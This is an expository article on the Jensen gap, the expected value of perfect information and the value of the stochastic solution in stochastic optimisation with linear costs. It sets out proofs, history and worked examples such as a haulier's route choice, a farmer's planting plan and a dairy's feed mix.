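# The Jensen gap and the expected value of perfect information in stochastic optimisation with linear objectives

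## Choosing before the costs are known

Stochastic optimisation is the study of how to make the best decision while some of the data are still random. Often the random data are costs, such as freight rates, travel times or fuel prices. A planner can replace each cost by its average and solve the problem once, or imagine learning the costs before every decision, solving the problem afresh each time, and averaging the resulting total costs. The second method never gives a higher figure than the first, and the difference is the Jensen gap. When the total cost is linear in the individual costs and the available choices are fixed, the gap is also the expected value of perfect information, which is the most that a planner who cares only about average cost should pay to learn the costs in advance.

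Suppose a haulier must book a lorry's route in advance. Route A costs 10. Route B costs 6 if the road is clear and 16 if it is congested, each with probability one half, so its average cost is 11. A haulier who plans with averages therefore books A. If a reliable forecast arrives before the booking, the haulier takes B on clear days and pays 6, and takes A on congested days and pays 10. The average cost falls to 8, so the forecast is worth 2 per trip. The forecast would be worth nothing if B did not exist, even though the haulier never uses B without a forecast.

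### Four values for one problem

The costs of the two routes form a cost vector c = (c_A, c_B), and the decision is a vector x = (x_A, x_B), where x = (1, 0) means "take A" and x = (0, 1) means "take B". The bill is c·x = c_A x_A + c_B x_B. This is a linear objective, in which each cost appears only multiplied by the amount of its activity. The feasible set X contains the decisions that the constraints allow, here the two vectors above. X is fixed because congestion changes the cost of route B but never closes it. If the haulier could split the load, X would also contain mixtures such as (½, ½), but no mixture costs less than the cheaper route, so the figures below would not change.

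A scenario is one possible cost vector together with its probability. The haulier faces two, (10, 6) and (10, 16), each with probability one half, and their mean is μ = (10, 11). The optimal value function v gives the lowest bill for any costs the haulier might face:

v(c) = min { c·x : x in X },

which for two routes is simply the smaller of c_A and c_B. Aldridge (2026), in *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance*, sets the problem up in this way and lets X be any closed set on which a cheapest decision exists. That takes in whole-number choices, such as one lorry on one route, as well as continuous ones.

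From these ingredients come four values, which differ in what the planner knows and in whose costs the planner pays.

The expected-value problem replaces every random input with its mean. Its optimal cost is EV = v(μ) = min(10, 11) = 10. A decision that attains this cost is called an average-cost decision, written x(μ), which for the haulier is route A. EV is the optimal cost for a hypothetical day on which route B costs exactly 11, which never happens.

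The expected result of the expected-value solution is EEV = E[c·x(μ)], where x(μ) is the average-cost decision and E denotes the average over scenarios. Route A costs 10 in both scenarios, so EEV = 10.

The here-and-now value, RP, is the lowest expected cost the planner can achieve when the decision must be fixed before the uncertainty resolves. For the haulier, it is the minimum of E[c·x] over X. Route A has an expected cost of 10 and route B has an expected cost of ½·6 + ½·16 = 11, so RP = 10. RP stands for "recourse problem", where recourse means decisions made after the uncertainty resolves that correct or complete the first one, such as buying extra stock when demand turns out high. The haulier has no recourse because there is nothing left to decide once the lorry is on the road.

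The wait-and-see value, WS = E[v(c)], is the average optimal cost when the planner learns the costs before choosing. For the two routes, WS = ½·min(10, 6) + ½·min(10, 16) = ½·6 + ½·10 = 8.

Three differences between these values carry names:

- The Jensen gap is the size of the difference between EV and WS. Here it is 10 − 8 = 2.
- The expected value of perfect information is EVPI = RP − WS, here also 2.
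- The value of the stochastic solution is VSS = EEV − RP, the expected saving from modelling the uncertainty instead of planning with averages. Here it is 10 − 10 = 0.

Neither EVPI nor VSS can be negative. A planner who receives information can always ignore it, so WS is at most RP. RP is the minimum over all candidate decisions, including the average-cost decision, so RP is at most EEV, provided that the average-cost decision is still feasible once the real data arrive. The gap and the EVPI are equal (both are 2 in this example) because, with a linear objective, the expected cost of a fixed decision depends on the costs only through their means.

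### Jensen's inequality

The gap takes its name from an inequality that the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906. It concerns what happens when one swaps the order of two operations, averaging and applying a function. A function is concave if the straight line joining any two points of its graph never rises above the graph, and convex if that line never falls below it. For a random quantity Z with a finite mean, Jensen's inequality is

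E[f(Z)] ≤ f(E[Z]) if f is concave, and E[f(Z)] ≥ f(E[Z]) if f is convex.

Z may be a single number or a vector of costs. For a linear function both statements hold, so the two sides are equal.

The two routes illustrate the concave case. On a graph of the haulier's best bill against the cost of route B, the bill rises at 45 degrees until B costs 10, then stays flat because the haulier switches to A. The bill is 6 in the scenario where B costs 6, and 10 in the scenario where B costs 16. At the mean cost of 11, the straight line joining these two points is at height 8, which is WS, while the graph is at height 10, which is EV. The Jensen gap is the vertical distance between the line and the graph at that cost. It comes entirely from the bend at 10. If both scenarios were on the same side of the bend, the line would lie along the graph and there would be no gap.

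The example becomes convex if the haulier is selling instead of buying. One customer pays 10 for the load, the other pays 6 or 16 with equal probability, and the seller's best revenue is the larger of the two offers. This is 11 at average prices, but with foreknowledge it averages ½·10 + ½·16 = 13. The inequality changes direction, but information is still worth 2. Profit and cost problems therefore have the same theory with the signs reversed.

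*Jensen gaps and the decomposition principle* (Hu and Wang, 2026) defines the gap of any function f as E[f(Z)] − f(E[Z]), which is nonnegative when f is convex. With this definition, the haulier's cost function v has a gap of −2, and −v has a gap of +2. Using the absolute value of the gap avoids this difference in sign.

Under their definition, the gap also depends on both how far Z spreads and how the function f bends. If f squares its input, the gap is the variance. For route B's cost, the variance is 25 (the average of 36 and 256 is 146, and 11 squared is 121), but when f is the haulier's choice of the cheaper route, the gap is only 2. Adding a straight-line function to f doesn't change the gap, as Hu and Wang point out, so costs that no decision can avoid don't make information more valuable, however uncertain they are. If the haulier owes a toll of 3 on either route, EV rises to 13 and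 WS to 11, and the gap is still 2. It would also stay at 2 if the haulier owed a levy proportional to route B's cost, whichever route the lorry took.

### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary comes from two literatures. One is linear programming, the optimisation of linear objectives under linear constraints. Dantzig (1955) extended it to random demand in *Linear Programming under Uncertainty*, which *Management Science* reprinted in 2004 as one of the ten most influential papers of its first fifty years. Dantzig's models divide activities into two or more stages. The planner must fix only the first-stage quantities in advance; the later ones depend on the earlier choices and on the demands that have occurred by then. Dantzig also assumed that, whatever the planner does first, there is a feasible way to continue.

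Madansky (1959), in *Some Results and Problems in Stochastic Linear Programming*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, set out to establish consistent terminology for the subject and distinguished two situations. In the "wait-and-see" situation, one observes the random elements and then solves an ordinary linear programme. In the "here-and-now" situation, one must fix the first decision without knowing what values the random elements will take. Madansky allowed criteria other than expected cost for here-and-now problems, including the probability of keeping the cost below a chosen limit.

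The paper uses a small factory as an example. Shipping an item to an outlet costs $1, demand is equally likely to be anything from 70 to 120, and the outlet covers any shortfall by buying locally at $2 an item. The best shipment is 95 items, with an expected cost of $107.50. If the factory knew demand beforehand and always had enough stock, it would ship exactly the number demanded, at an average cost of $95. The difference, $12.50, is the EVPI in later terminology.

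Planning with averages got its name, the "expected value solution", at about the same time. Madansky (1960), in *Use of the "expected value solution" in linear programming under uncertainty*, compared it with the more cautious "fat" technique, which replaces the random inputs with pessimistic estimates. His *Inequalities for Stochastic Linear Programming Problems*, also from 1960, gave bounds on the values involved and conditions under which planning with the mean demand loses nothing.

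The value of information came from the second literature, statistical decision theory, where the practical question was how much to sample before acting. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) treated it alongside opportunity loss, the shortfall of a decision against the best one in hindsight. Aldridge names that book and a 1966 work by Howard as the classical sources for EVPI. Avriel and Williams applied the idea in Dantzig's field in *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* (1970), which described EVPI as an upper bound on what a planner should spend on any survey or investigation.

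Through the 1970s, researchers who could not solve a large stochastic programme often computed bounds on its EVPI instead. In 1982 Birge, in *The value of the stochastic solution*, proposed bounding the value of the stochastic solution (VSS), which is the benefit of solving the stochastic programme rather than the deterministic one that replaces random quantities with their expected values. In 2012 Maggioni and Wallace, in *Analyzing the quality of the expected value solution in stochastic programming*, described VSS as the normal measure of how much a stochastic model matters.

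The term "Jensen gap" is newer and comes from another field. Gao, Sitharam and Roitberg (2017) used it in *Bounds on the Jensen gap, and implications for mean-concentrated distributions* for the difference between the two sides of Jensen's inequality, with statistical mechanics among the intended applications. Machine-learning researchers use "regret" for the extra cost of a decision compared with the best decision for the realised costs. The haulier on route A has a regret of 4 on clear days and 0 on congested ones, which averages 2.

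### Buying information and modelling uncertainty

EVPI and VSS are easily confused because both put a monetary value on uncertainty, but they inform different decisions. EVPI matters to someone who could find out more before acting, for example by commissioning a forecast or drilling a test well. If the haulier can buy the forecaster's call for 1.50, it is worth buying because the average outlay drops from 10 to 9.50. At 2.50 it is not worth buying, and neither is any less reliable forecast at that price. When nothing more can be learned before acting, VSS helps decide whether to build a model with scenarios and probabilities or just use averages. Birge and Louveaux (2011), in *Introduction to Stochastic Programming*, make the same distinction and regard VSS as the more relevant figure when no further information is available.

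Perfect information is worth 2 to the haulier, but a model of the uncertainty is worth nothing, because choosing by average cost already gives the best route available without a forecast.

In the standard teaching example in Birge and Louveaux, the VSS and the EVPI are both positive. A farmer divides 500 acres between wheat, corn and sugar beet before knowing whether yields will be average, 20% higher or 20% lower, each with probability one third. Beet sells at $36 a ton up to a quota of 6,000 tons and at $10 a ton beyond it. If the farmer plans for average yields, he plants 300 acres of beet, exactly enough to fill the quota in an average year. In a good year those acres produce 7,200 tons, and the last 1,200 sell at the low price. The plan that accounts for all three yields has only 250 acres of beet and never exceeds the quota. It raises the expected profit from $107,240 to $108,390, so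 the VSS is $1,150. Knowing the yields before planting would raise the expected profit to $115,406, so the EVPI is $7,016.

*Securing the Flow* (2026), a study of routes and storage for seaborne energy when disruptions may strike the straits that tankers pass through, shows the opposite pattern from the haulier's model. Its first-stage decisions are routes and inventories, and it has nine scenarios. Replacing the average-based plan with the stochastic one saves 787, or 1.3% of the total cost, while perfect foresight would save a further 16, or 0.03%. The stochastic plan does almost as well as a plan made with full knowledge, so a better forecast would save little.

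| Value (as a cost) | Two routes | Farm, in dollars | Energy shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| WS | 8 | −115,406 | 58,386.3 |
| RP | 10 | −108,390 | 58,402.2 |
| EEV | 10 | −107,240 | 59,189.6 |
| EVPI = RP − WS | 2 | 7,016 | 15.9 |
| VSS = EEV − RP | 0 | 1,150 | 787.4 |

The table lists the farm's profits as negative costs. It omits the farm's Jensen gap, which would not equal the EVPI. The profit at average yields is $118,600, which differs from the wait-and-see average by $3,194, while the EVPI is $7,016. Unlike the haulier, who is uncertain only about the prices of a fixed list of choices, the farmer is uncertain about yields, which enter the constraints, and can still buy and sell after the harvest.

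## Why the Jensen gap equals the value of perfect information

In any problem, the value of perfect information is the difference EV − WS plus a correction:

EVPI = RP − WS = (EV − WS) + (RP − EV).

For the farm, with profits written as negative costs, EV − WS is −3,194 and the correction, RP − EV, is 10,210, so the EVPI is 7,016. For the haulier, RP and EV are both 10, so the correction is zero and the Jensen gap equals the EVPI. A linear objective and a fixed feasible set guarantee that RP = EV. They also make v concave, which is why Jensen's inequality applies to the difference between EV and WS.

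### The proof

Fix a decision x and let the costs vary. The bill c·x is then a linear function of c. Each decision in X has its own linear function, and v(c) is the lowest of their values at c. To see that such a minimum is concave, take two cost vectors c₁ and c₂ and a mixture m = λc₁ + (1 − λ)c₂, with λ between 0 and 1. Let y be a cheapest decision at the costs m. Then

v(m) = m·y = λ c₁·y + (1 − λ) c₂·y ≥ λ v(c₁) + (1 − λ) v(c₂).

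The inequality holds because y is feasible at c₁ and at c₂ but may not be optimal at either. The graph of v therefore never falls below the line segment joining any two of its points.

This argument takes convex combinations only of cost vectors, not of decisions, so it holds even when X is a set of isolated points. For example, a firm deciding which of 20 warehouses to open has 2²⁰ separate plans, and its optimal value function is still concave. As Aldridge notes, v is concave for every feasible set.

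Next, compare RP with EV. The expected cost of a fixed decision is

E[c·x] = E[c₁x₁ + … + c_d x_d] = μ₁x₁ + … + μ_d x_d = μ·x,

where c₁, …, c_d now stand for the separate entries of the cost vector. This needs finite means and nothing else. The costs may be skewed, and they may rise and fall together. Minimising expected cost over X is therefore the same problem as minimising μ·x over X, so RP = v(μ) = EV. The average-cost decision x(μ) solves that problem, so its true expected cost, EEV, is also v(μ). Hence

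RP = EV = EEV = v(μ), VSS = 0, and EVPI = v(μ) − E[v(c)].

The last expression is the Jensen gap, which is also the expected regret of x(μ). In a scenario with costs c, the regret is c·x(μ) − v(c), which cannot be negative because x(μ) was one of the options. The average regret is μ·x(μ) − E[v(c)], or v(μ) − E[v(c)]. If several decisions tie for cheapest at the mean costs, their regrets can differ in each scenario, but their average regrets are equal. For example, if route A cost 11 instead of 10, choosing A would mean a regret of 5 on clear days and choosing B would mean a regret of 5 on congested days, so both would average 2.5.

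The EVPI depends on the joint distribution of the costs, not only on the means that determine which decision to take. Suppose two roads each cost 6 or 16 with equal probability, so that RP is 11. If the roads are always congested together, WS is also 11 and the EVPI is 0. If they are congested independently, at least one is clear with probability 3/4, so WS is 8.5 and the EVPI is 2.5. If exactly one is clear each day, WS is 6 and the EVPI is 5.

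### What must be linear

The proof needs the objective to be linear in the uncertain costs, but not in the decision. Each decision can also have a known cost h(x), such as the rent of a depot or a production cost that rises faster than output. The total, c·x + h(x), is still a straight-line function of c for each x, so v is still concave. The expected cost of x becomes μ·x + h(x), and the rest of the proof works the same way with h(x) included. Aldridge uses this more general objective, and h can include fixed charges and quantity discounts as long as a cheapest decision exists.

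Both values in the comparison have to include the known term. Suppose a workshop sells x units at a price of 2 or 6, each with probability one half, and making x units costs x²/2. If the price p is known, the best output is x = p, and the net cost is −p² + p²/2 = −p²/2. This is −8 at the average price of 4 but averages −10 over the two prices, so information is worth 2. Without the production cost, the two figures become −16 and −20, and information appears to be worth 4. The formula for quadratic problems in *Regret Equals Covariance* (Aldridge, 2026) leaves out the quadratic term in this way. Aldridge's later paper notes that the omission doubles the EVPI.

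A more common mistake is to average the wrong quantity. Suppose a driver covers 100 km at 30 km/h on bad days and 60 km/h on good days, and the two are equally likely. The trip takes 3.33 or 1.67 hours, an average of 2.5 hours. At the average speed of 45 km/h, it would take 2.22 hours. The average time is longer because travel time, distance divided by speed, is a convex function of speed. If there is only one road, the driver has no decision to make, so information has no value, yet an EV computed from the average speed differs from WS by 17 minutes.

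Suppose the driver could also take a train that always needs 2.4 hours. A planner who averages speeds estimates 2.22 hours for the car and chooses it, although it takes 2.5 hours on average. This choice adds six minutes to the average trip, so the VSS is positive. A driver who knew the traffic would take the car on good days and the train on bad ones, averaging 2.03 hours. The EVPI is therefore 2.4 − 2.03 hours, or 22 minutes, whereas EV − WS is only 11 minutes. If the planner averages travel times instead of speeds, EV rises to 2.4 hours, and the gap and the EVPI are both 22 minutes. Averaging the hours per kilometre has the same effect and corresponds to a speed of 40 km/h.

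The average of a product can also differ from the product of the averages. If a trip is equally likely to burn 10 litres of fuel at 1 a litre or 20 litres at 2 a litre, the average fuel bill is 25, but the average price times the average consumption is 22.5.

A problem with finitely many decisions can always be made linear. Let C_k be the full cost of the k-th decision in a given scenario, however complicated it is to calculate. This cost is linear in the vector (C₁, …, C_K), so the EVPI is again a Jensen gap, equal to the smallest of the means E[C_k] minus the mean of the smallest C_k. However, the planner now has to average the full cost of every decision, whereas with costs linear in the original data, 20 average warehouse costs are enough to calculate the expected cost of all million plans.

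### Costs that the decision does not change

The proof also requires x(μ) to be feasible in every scenario. If the uncertainty can make some decisions infeasible, as when a road may close, c·x(μ) may be the cost of a decision the planner cannot carry out.

The decision must also not change the probabilities of the costs. Suppose the haulier's fleet is large enough to slow the traffic. Route A costs 10 a trip. While the fleet uses A, route B is congested one day in five and costs 8 on average. The planner moves the fleet to B to save 2 a trip, but the extra traffic congests B on half of all days and raises its average cost to 11, which is more than A costs. The average cost vector μ now depends on the decision, so no single μ gives the expected cost of every option.

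Brown and Smith (2022), in their review and tutorial *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, point out that a modeller can always rewrite such a problem so that the probabilities are fixed. The modeller draws random numbers that the decision cannot influence and computes the outcome from those numbers and the decision. However, they warn that different rewritings can lead to different bounds.

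Suppose each of the two roads that cost 6 or 16 is congested on half of the days when the fleet uses it. If a model uses one random draw for both roads, they are always congested together and the EVPI is 0. If it uses an independent draw for each road, the EVPI is 2.5. The fleet's records fit both models equally well, because they don't include what the other road would have cost with the fleet's lorries on it. The best decision without information is the same in both models, but the EVPI depends on an assumption that cannot be tested against the records.

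### Planners who dislike risk

The equality also requires the planner to be risk-neutral, meaning that only the average cost matters. A common model of risk aversion is exponential utility, which values an amount of money w at −exp(−w/R). R is the risk tolerance, and a smaller R means stronger aversion to risk. Under this utility, a random cost C is exactly as bad as a certain cost of

R · ln E[exp(C/R)],

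which decision analysts call its certain equivalent. The most the planner would pay for information is the certain equivalent of the best uninformed choice minus the certain equivalent of the informed one.

For the haulier, let R be 4. Without a forecast, the haulier takes route A, which costs 10 for certain, because route B is as bad as a certain cost of 13.54. With a forecast, the cost is 6 or 10, which is as bad as a certain cost of 4 · ln(½e^1.5 + ½e^2.5), or about 8.48. The haulier would therefore pay at most 1.52 for the forecast, compared with 2 under risk neutrality. The amount is lower because the forecast saves 4 half of the time and nothing otherwise, and a risk-averse buyer would pay less than the average saving.

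Risk aversion can also raise the value of information. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, considers an oil company deciding whether to drill a well. The well is worth $10 million on average, but its value follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation is twice that, and not drilling is worth nothing. Perfect information is worth $3.96 million if the company is risk-neutral, and $4.90 million if it has exponential utility with a risk tolerance of $100 million. The company would drill without information in both cases, but risk aversion reduces the value of doing so by $2 million. It reduces the value of deciding with perfect information by only about $1.1 million, because the informed company avoids unprofitable wells.

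The effect of risk aversion on the value of perfect information depends on whether the planner would take the risk without information. *Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information* covers the choice between accepting and rejecting an uncertain investment. The more risk-averse of two people values perfect information less if both would reject the investment uninformed, and more if both would accept it. An earlier result by Mehrez, in *The Effect of Risk Aversion on the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, is that a risk-neutral planner will pay at least as much for perfect information as a risk-averse one when a project loses money or breaks even on average. This applies to the haulier's original choice, because switching from A to B costs 1 more on average.

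Suppose route A cost 12 instead of 10. Without the forecast, a risk-neutral haulier would then choose B, and the forecast would be worth 2 to them. It would be worth 2.39 to a haulier with a risk tolerance of 20, who would also choose B without it, and 1.97 to one with a risk tolerance of 4, who would choose A without it. So the value rises and then falls as risk aversion grows. Bickel cites a 1981 proof by Hilton that no general rule connects the degree of risk aversion with the value of information.

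The equality fails here for the same reason it failed with average speeds. The planner now minimises the average of exp(c·x/R), which is not linear in c, so the choice depends on the spread of the costs as well as their means.

### The price of deciding without knowing the costs

The here-and-now and wait-and-see planners differ in a single constraint. Let x(c) be the decision taken when the costs are c. The wait-and-see planner minimises E[c·x(c)] and can choose a different x(c) for each scenario. *Multi-objective stochastic linear programming with recourse and flexible decision making* (2024) obtains the here-and-now problem from this one by requiring the decision to be the same in all scenarios. This requirement is usually called nonanticipativity, and the EVPI is the amount it adds to the expected cost.

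In optimisation one can often replace a constraint with a charge for breaking it. The right charge is the constraint's shadow price. In this problem it has a simple form. Allow the planner to see c and choose any x(c) in X, but add a charge of (μ − c)·x(c) to the bill. The total is

c·x(c) + (μ − c)·x(c) = μ·x(c).

Adding the charge (μ − c)·x to the actual cost c·x gives μ·x, so the informed planner minimises μ·x whatever c turns out to be. The best choice is x(μ), with total cost v(μ), so knowing c no longer gives an advantage. A planner who fixes x in advance loses nothing on average from the scheme, because the expected charge on a fixed decision is E[(μ − c)·x] = 0.

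For the haulier, this charge is a tax of 5 on using route B on clear days and a subsidy of 5 on congested days. Route B then costs 11 every day, so the haulier takes A and pays 10 whatever the forecast. A haulier who kept using B on clear days would pay an average of 2.5 in tax to save an average of 2. Any tax from 4 to 6, with an equal subsidy on congested days, makes B cost at least 10 in both scenarios and removes the benefit of the forecast.

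Higle and Sen (2006), in *Multistage stochastic convex programs*, describe these charges as a tax system for farmers who must plant before they know the weather. The government might tax certain crops in wet years and subsidise them in dry ones, with the two balancing on average. They prove that the EVPI must be zero if optimal charges can be independent of information the planner lacks, which corrected earlier claims by Dempster. With a single decision, this follows because a tax rate that is the same in every scenario and averages zero must be zero, and a zero tax leaves the informed planner's advantage unchanged.

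The idea of a shadow price of information goes back to work by Rockafellar and Wets in the mid-1970s. Pennanen and Perkkiö (2017), in *Shadow price of information in discrete time stochastic optimization*, define it through small departures from the constraint. Let φ(z) be the lowest expected cost when the planner fixes x in advance but then applies a given adjustment z(c) that depends on the costs. A random vector y is a shadow price of information if

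φ(z) ≥ φ(0) + E[z(c)·y] for every bounded adjustment z.

With linear costs, y = c − μ satisfies this condition. The adjusted decision x + z(c) must lie in X, so it costs at least v(μ) at the mean costs. The rest of its expected cost is E[(c − μ)·(x + z(c))], which equals E[(c − μ)·z(c)] because x is fixed. Pennanen and Perkkiö's general theory assumes a convex problem, but this calculation also works when X consists of whole-number decisions.

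Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, use such charges to bound problems that are too large to solve. They maximise rewards. In terms of costs, their method gives the planner more information than is really available, which they call an information relaxation, and adds a penalty p(x, c) to the cost. The penalty is dual feasible if its average is at most zero for every decision rule that uses only the information really available. With a single decision, this gives, for every x in X,

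E[c·x] ≥ E[c·x + p(x, c)] ≥ E[ min { c·y + p(y, c) : y in X } ].

The first step holds because the penalty averages at most zero for a fixed decision, and the second because the informed planner could have chosen x too. The right-hand side is therefore a lower bound on RP. With no penalty, the bound is WS, and RP exceeds it by the EVPI. Brown and colleagues prove that there is always a dual feasible penalty that makes the bound equal to RP. In their test for whether a decision rule and a penalty are both optimal, the rule must incur zero penalty on average and must still be optimal for the informed planner who faces the penalty. The decision x(μ) and the penalty (μ − c)·x meet both conditions.

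Brown and Smith's ideal penalty at each stage is the current reward plus the best value attainable afterwards, minus the average of that sum given what the planner really knows. The haulier makes only one decision, so the penalty is the reward, −c·x, minus its average, −μ·x. This equals (μ − c)·x, the same charge as before. With an ideal penalty, the informed planner's total equals the optimal value in every scenario. The haulier's total, for example, is 10 on both clear and congested days. A simulation would therefore return the exact answer on its first draw.

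For a single decision with linear costs, this penalty is easy to calculate, but minimising μ·x directly is just as easy. The method is more useful when decisions are made in sequence. Brown, Smith and Sun study a firm that reorders stock over ten periods, with 19 possible levels of demand and three possible ordering costs, and never observes the demand distribution. Finding the best policy exactly would mean solving about 10¹² optimisation problems. If the firm knew all demands and costs in advance, each scenario would be a simple deterministic problem, and averaging over simulated scenarios would give a lower bound on the cost, though such bounds are often weak without a penalty.

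The ideal penalty would make the lower bound equal to the optimal cost, but it depends on the optimal future costs, which are unknown. The authors therefore approximate those costs by looking only a few periods ahead. Any penalty they build this way still gives a valid bound, because its average is zero for every policy that does not use future information. Simulating a practical ordering rule gives an upper bound on the optimal cost, so a better rule could save at most the difference between the two bounds.

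The informed firm's choices can also show how to improve the rule. In the inventory problem, a rule that looked only at the current period tended to order too much, while the informed firm ordered less before demand fell. This led to a better rule that allows for a possible fall in demand.

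## When the average-cost decision loses and when it does not

Only a planner who sees the costs before deciding can achieve a lower expected cost than the average-cost decision x(μ). The expected regret of x(μ) relative to that planner is the Jensen gap. Because regret is never negative, losses under some costs cannot be offset by gains under others, so the gap is zero only if x(μ) is optimal for the realised costs with probability one.

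### The zero-gap theorem

Suppose the costs have finite means and every cost vector has a cheapest decision in X. The following statements are then equivalent:

1. The EVPI, and therefore the Jensen gap, is zero.
2. x(μ) is optimal for almost every cost vector, that is, with probability one.
3. v is affine on the convex hull of the possible costs.

An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, so its graph has no bends. The convex hull of the possible costs is the set of all weighted averages of the possible cost vectors.

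The first two statements are equivalent because the regret is never negative, so its mean is zero exactly when it is zero with probability one.

To show that the second statement implies the third, let G be the set of cost vectors at which x(μ) is optimal. A vector c belongs to G if c·x(μ) ≤ c·y for every y in X. Both sides are linear in c, so if the inequality holds at two cost vectors, it holds at any mixture of them. G is therefore convex, and it is also closed. If G contains almost every cost vector, it contains the whole convex hull, where v(c) = c·x(μ) is linear.

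Finally, suppose v(c) = a·c + b on the convex hull. Then E[v(c)] = a·μ + b, which equals v(μ) because the mean lies in the hull. The gap is therefore zero, which completes the proof that the conditions are equivalent.

Aldridge obtains the third condition from the equality case of Jensen's inequality. De Lara and Gossner (2022), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove a version of the second for both perfect and imperfect information. In their model, a decision maker assigns probabilities to states of the world and maximises expected payoff. Expected payoff is linear in the probabilities, so the probabilities correspond to the costs, with the sign reversed. Information is worthless exactly when some action that was optimal beforehand almost surely remains optimal afterwards.

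They also show that in this case every action that tied for best beforehand must remain optimal. The same reasoning applies to costs, because decisions that tie at μ have equal average regret, so if one has zero average regret, they all do. If two routes tie for the lowest average cost, information has positive value whenever there is any chance that their costs will differ.

### Cones of optimality

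Multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves the cheapest decision unchanged, so the set G is a cone, meaning that it contains every positive multiple of each of its points. In a linear programme, each corner of X has its own cone of cost vectors for which it is optimal. *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* (Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes these cones using the edges of X. A corner is optimal at costs c if c·δ ≥ 0 for the direction δ of every edge that leaves it, because then no move along an edge lowers the bill. When X is bounded, the cones cover all possible cost vectors. Neighbouring cones share a boundary, on which both corners are optimal.

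Suppose a dairy must give each cow at least 4 units of protein and 4 of fibre. A kilo of the first feed has 3 units of protein and 1 of fibre, and a kilo of the second has 1 and 3. The feasible set has three corners: 4 kilos of the first feed, 4 kilos of the second, or 1 kilo of each. The edges leaving the mixed ration have directions (3, −1) and (−1, 3), so the mixed ration is cheapest when

3c₁ − c₂ ≥ 0 and 3c₂ − c₁ ≥ 0.

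This cone contains the price pairs in which neither feed costs more than three times as much as the other. On a graph of the two prices, it is a wedge around the diagonal.

Let both prices average 2, so that x(μ) is the mixed ration and costs 4. If each price is independently 1 or 3 with equal probability, the bill varies between 2 and 6, but the prices never leave the wedge, so the EVPI is zero. If each price is 0.5 or 3.5, one feed costs seven times as much as the other half the time. Buying only the cheap feed then costs 2 instead of 4, so the EVPI is 1. If the two prices always rise and fall together, so that their ratio stays at 1, the EVPI is zero however much they vary.

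The gap is thus positive only if the cost vector sometimes falls outside the cone that contains μ. If μ lies on a boundary, it belongs to several cones, and the gap is zero only if the cost vector always lies in all of them. A cost vector just across a boundary adds little to the gap, because the two neighbouring decisions have equal cost on the boundary.

A charge that no decision can avoid, such as the haulier's toll, never changes which decision is cheapest. Other costs could change it in principle but are unlikely to in practice. In an example from Bennouna and colleagues, a city is looking for the cheapest subway line between two points in the north. Construction costs far to the south may be very uncertain, but they are unlikely to affect the choice. The city needs to learn only how the lines that could turn out cheapest differ in cost. If there is only one such line, no field study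 is needed.

### Cost ranges in linear-programming software

Linear-programming software often reports how far each objective coefficient can move before the solution changes. In an Excel report reproduced in Operations Research Models and Methods' *Sensitivity Analysis*, a coefficient of 18 can range from 13.26 to 26.81 while the current solution remains optimal. SAS offers a similar report for an oil-blending problem with widely varying crude costs and jet-fuel prices. If the software solves the problem at the mean costs, such a range is a slice parallel to one axis through the cone that contains μ. If only that cost is uncertain and it never leaves the range, the gap is zero.

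For an activity that the optimal plan does not use, the range has only one limit. The University of Texas' *Sensitivity Analysis* explains, for a maximisation problem, that making an unused activity less attractive cannot bring it into the plan. The haulier books route A, so route B's cost can rise by any amount without changing that choice.

Separate ranges are less helpful when several costs vary at once. The University of Notre Dame's *Sensitivity analysis* works through a maximisation problem with three objective coefficients. If they change by d₁, d₂ and d₃, the solution remains optimal as long as

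8.25 + 0.75d₁ − d₂ + 0.25d₃ ≥ 0,
2.875 + 1.125d₁ − 0.125d₃ ≥ 0,
0.125 − 0.125d₁ + 0.125d₃ ≥ 0.

These inequalities describe the cone near the original coefficients. If only one coefficient changes, d₁ can range from −2.56 to 1, and d₃ from −1 to 23. But if d₁ is 1 and d₃ is −1, each within its own range, the last inequality fails and another solution is better. If both are 5, all three inequalities hold, although d₁ is far above its separate limit. Wherever all three hold, the optimal value is 18.75 + 5.25d₁ + 0.75d₃, which is affine, as the zero-gap theorem requires.

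*The Tolerance Approach to Sensitivity Analysis in Linear Programming* replaces the separate ranges with a single percentage. The same solution is optimal as long as every coefficient is within that percentage of its estimate. For the dairy the percentage is 50%, because prices between 1 and 3 cannot differ by more than a factor of three.

When every decision is a yes or a no and each cost has a known lowest and highest value, one extra calculation can show that the gap is zero whatever the probabilities. It checks whether x(μ) is still optimal when every cost it incurs is at its highest value and every other cost is at its lowest. If so, x(μ) is optimal for all costs within the limits, because no other combination of costs makes any alternative compare better with x(μ).

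The reported ranges can be too narrow. Most software tests whether a basis, the set of variables the algorithm uses to describe a corner, remains optimal. Several bases can describe the same corner, so the basis may change while the decision does not. *Parametric LP Analysis* (Holder, 2010) shows how to find the full interval over which the optimal value is linear as the costs move in a given direction. The set of optimal decisions is the same throughout that interval, except at its ends. *Sensitivity analysis in linear programming* (1997) also warns of problems with the output of standard software. A reported range can therefore prove that the gap is zero, but a cost outside it does not prove that the gap is positive.

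*Decision making under uncertainty* (2000) raises a more basic objection, that the stability of a solution has little to do with whether it is optimal under uncertainty. With linear costs and a fixed feasible set, x(μ) is the best advance decision even if the range is tiny. The range indicates only whether the planner could gain from learning the costs. When the constraints are uncertain, even a wide range does not guarantee that planning for the average works well. *Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming*, by Higle and Wallace, gives an example in which the same products are worth making at every level of demand, but planning for average demand can lead to a heavy loss.

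### How the loss begins

Suppose route A costs 10 and route B costs 11 + δ or 11 − δ with equal probability. When δ is at most 1, route B is never cheaper than A and the gap is zero. When δ is larger, B is cheaper by δ − 1 on half the days, so the gap is (δ − 1)/2. At δ = 5 this gives the haulier's original figure of 2.

If route B's average cost is 10 instead of 11, the mean lies on the boundary between the two cones. The haulier then saves δ by switching to B on its cheap days, however small δ is, so the gap is δ/2.

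The loss begins differently when the best decision changes gradually. The workshop with the quadratic production cost makes p units when it knows the price p, at a net cost of −p²/2. If the price is 4 + δ or 4 − δ with equal probability, the gap is

½·(4 + δ)²/2 + ½·(4 − δ)²/2 − 4²/2 = δ²/2,

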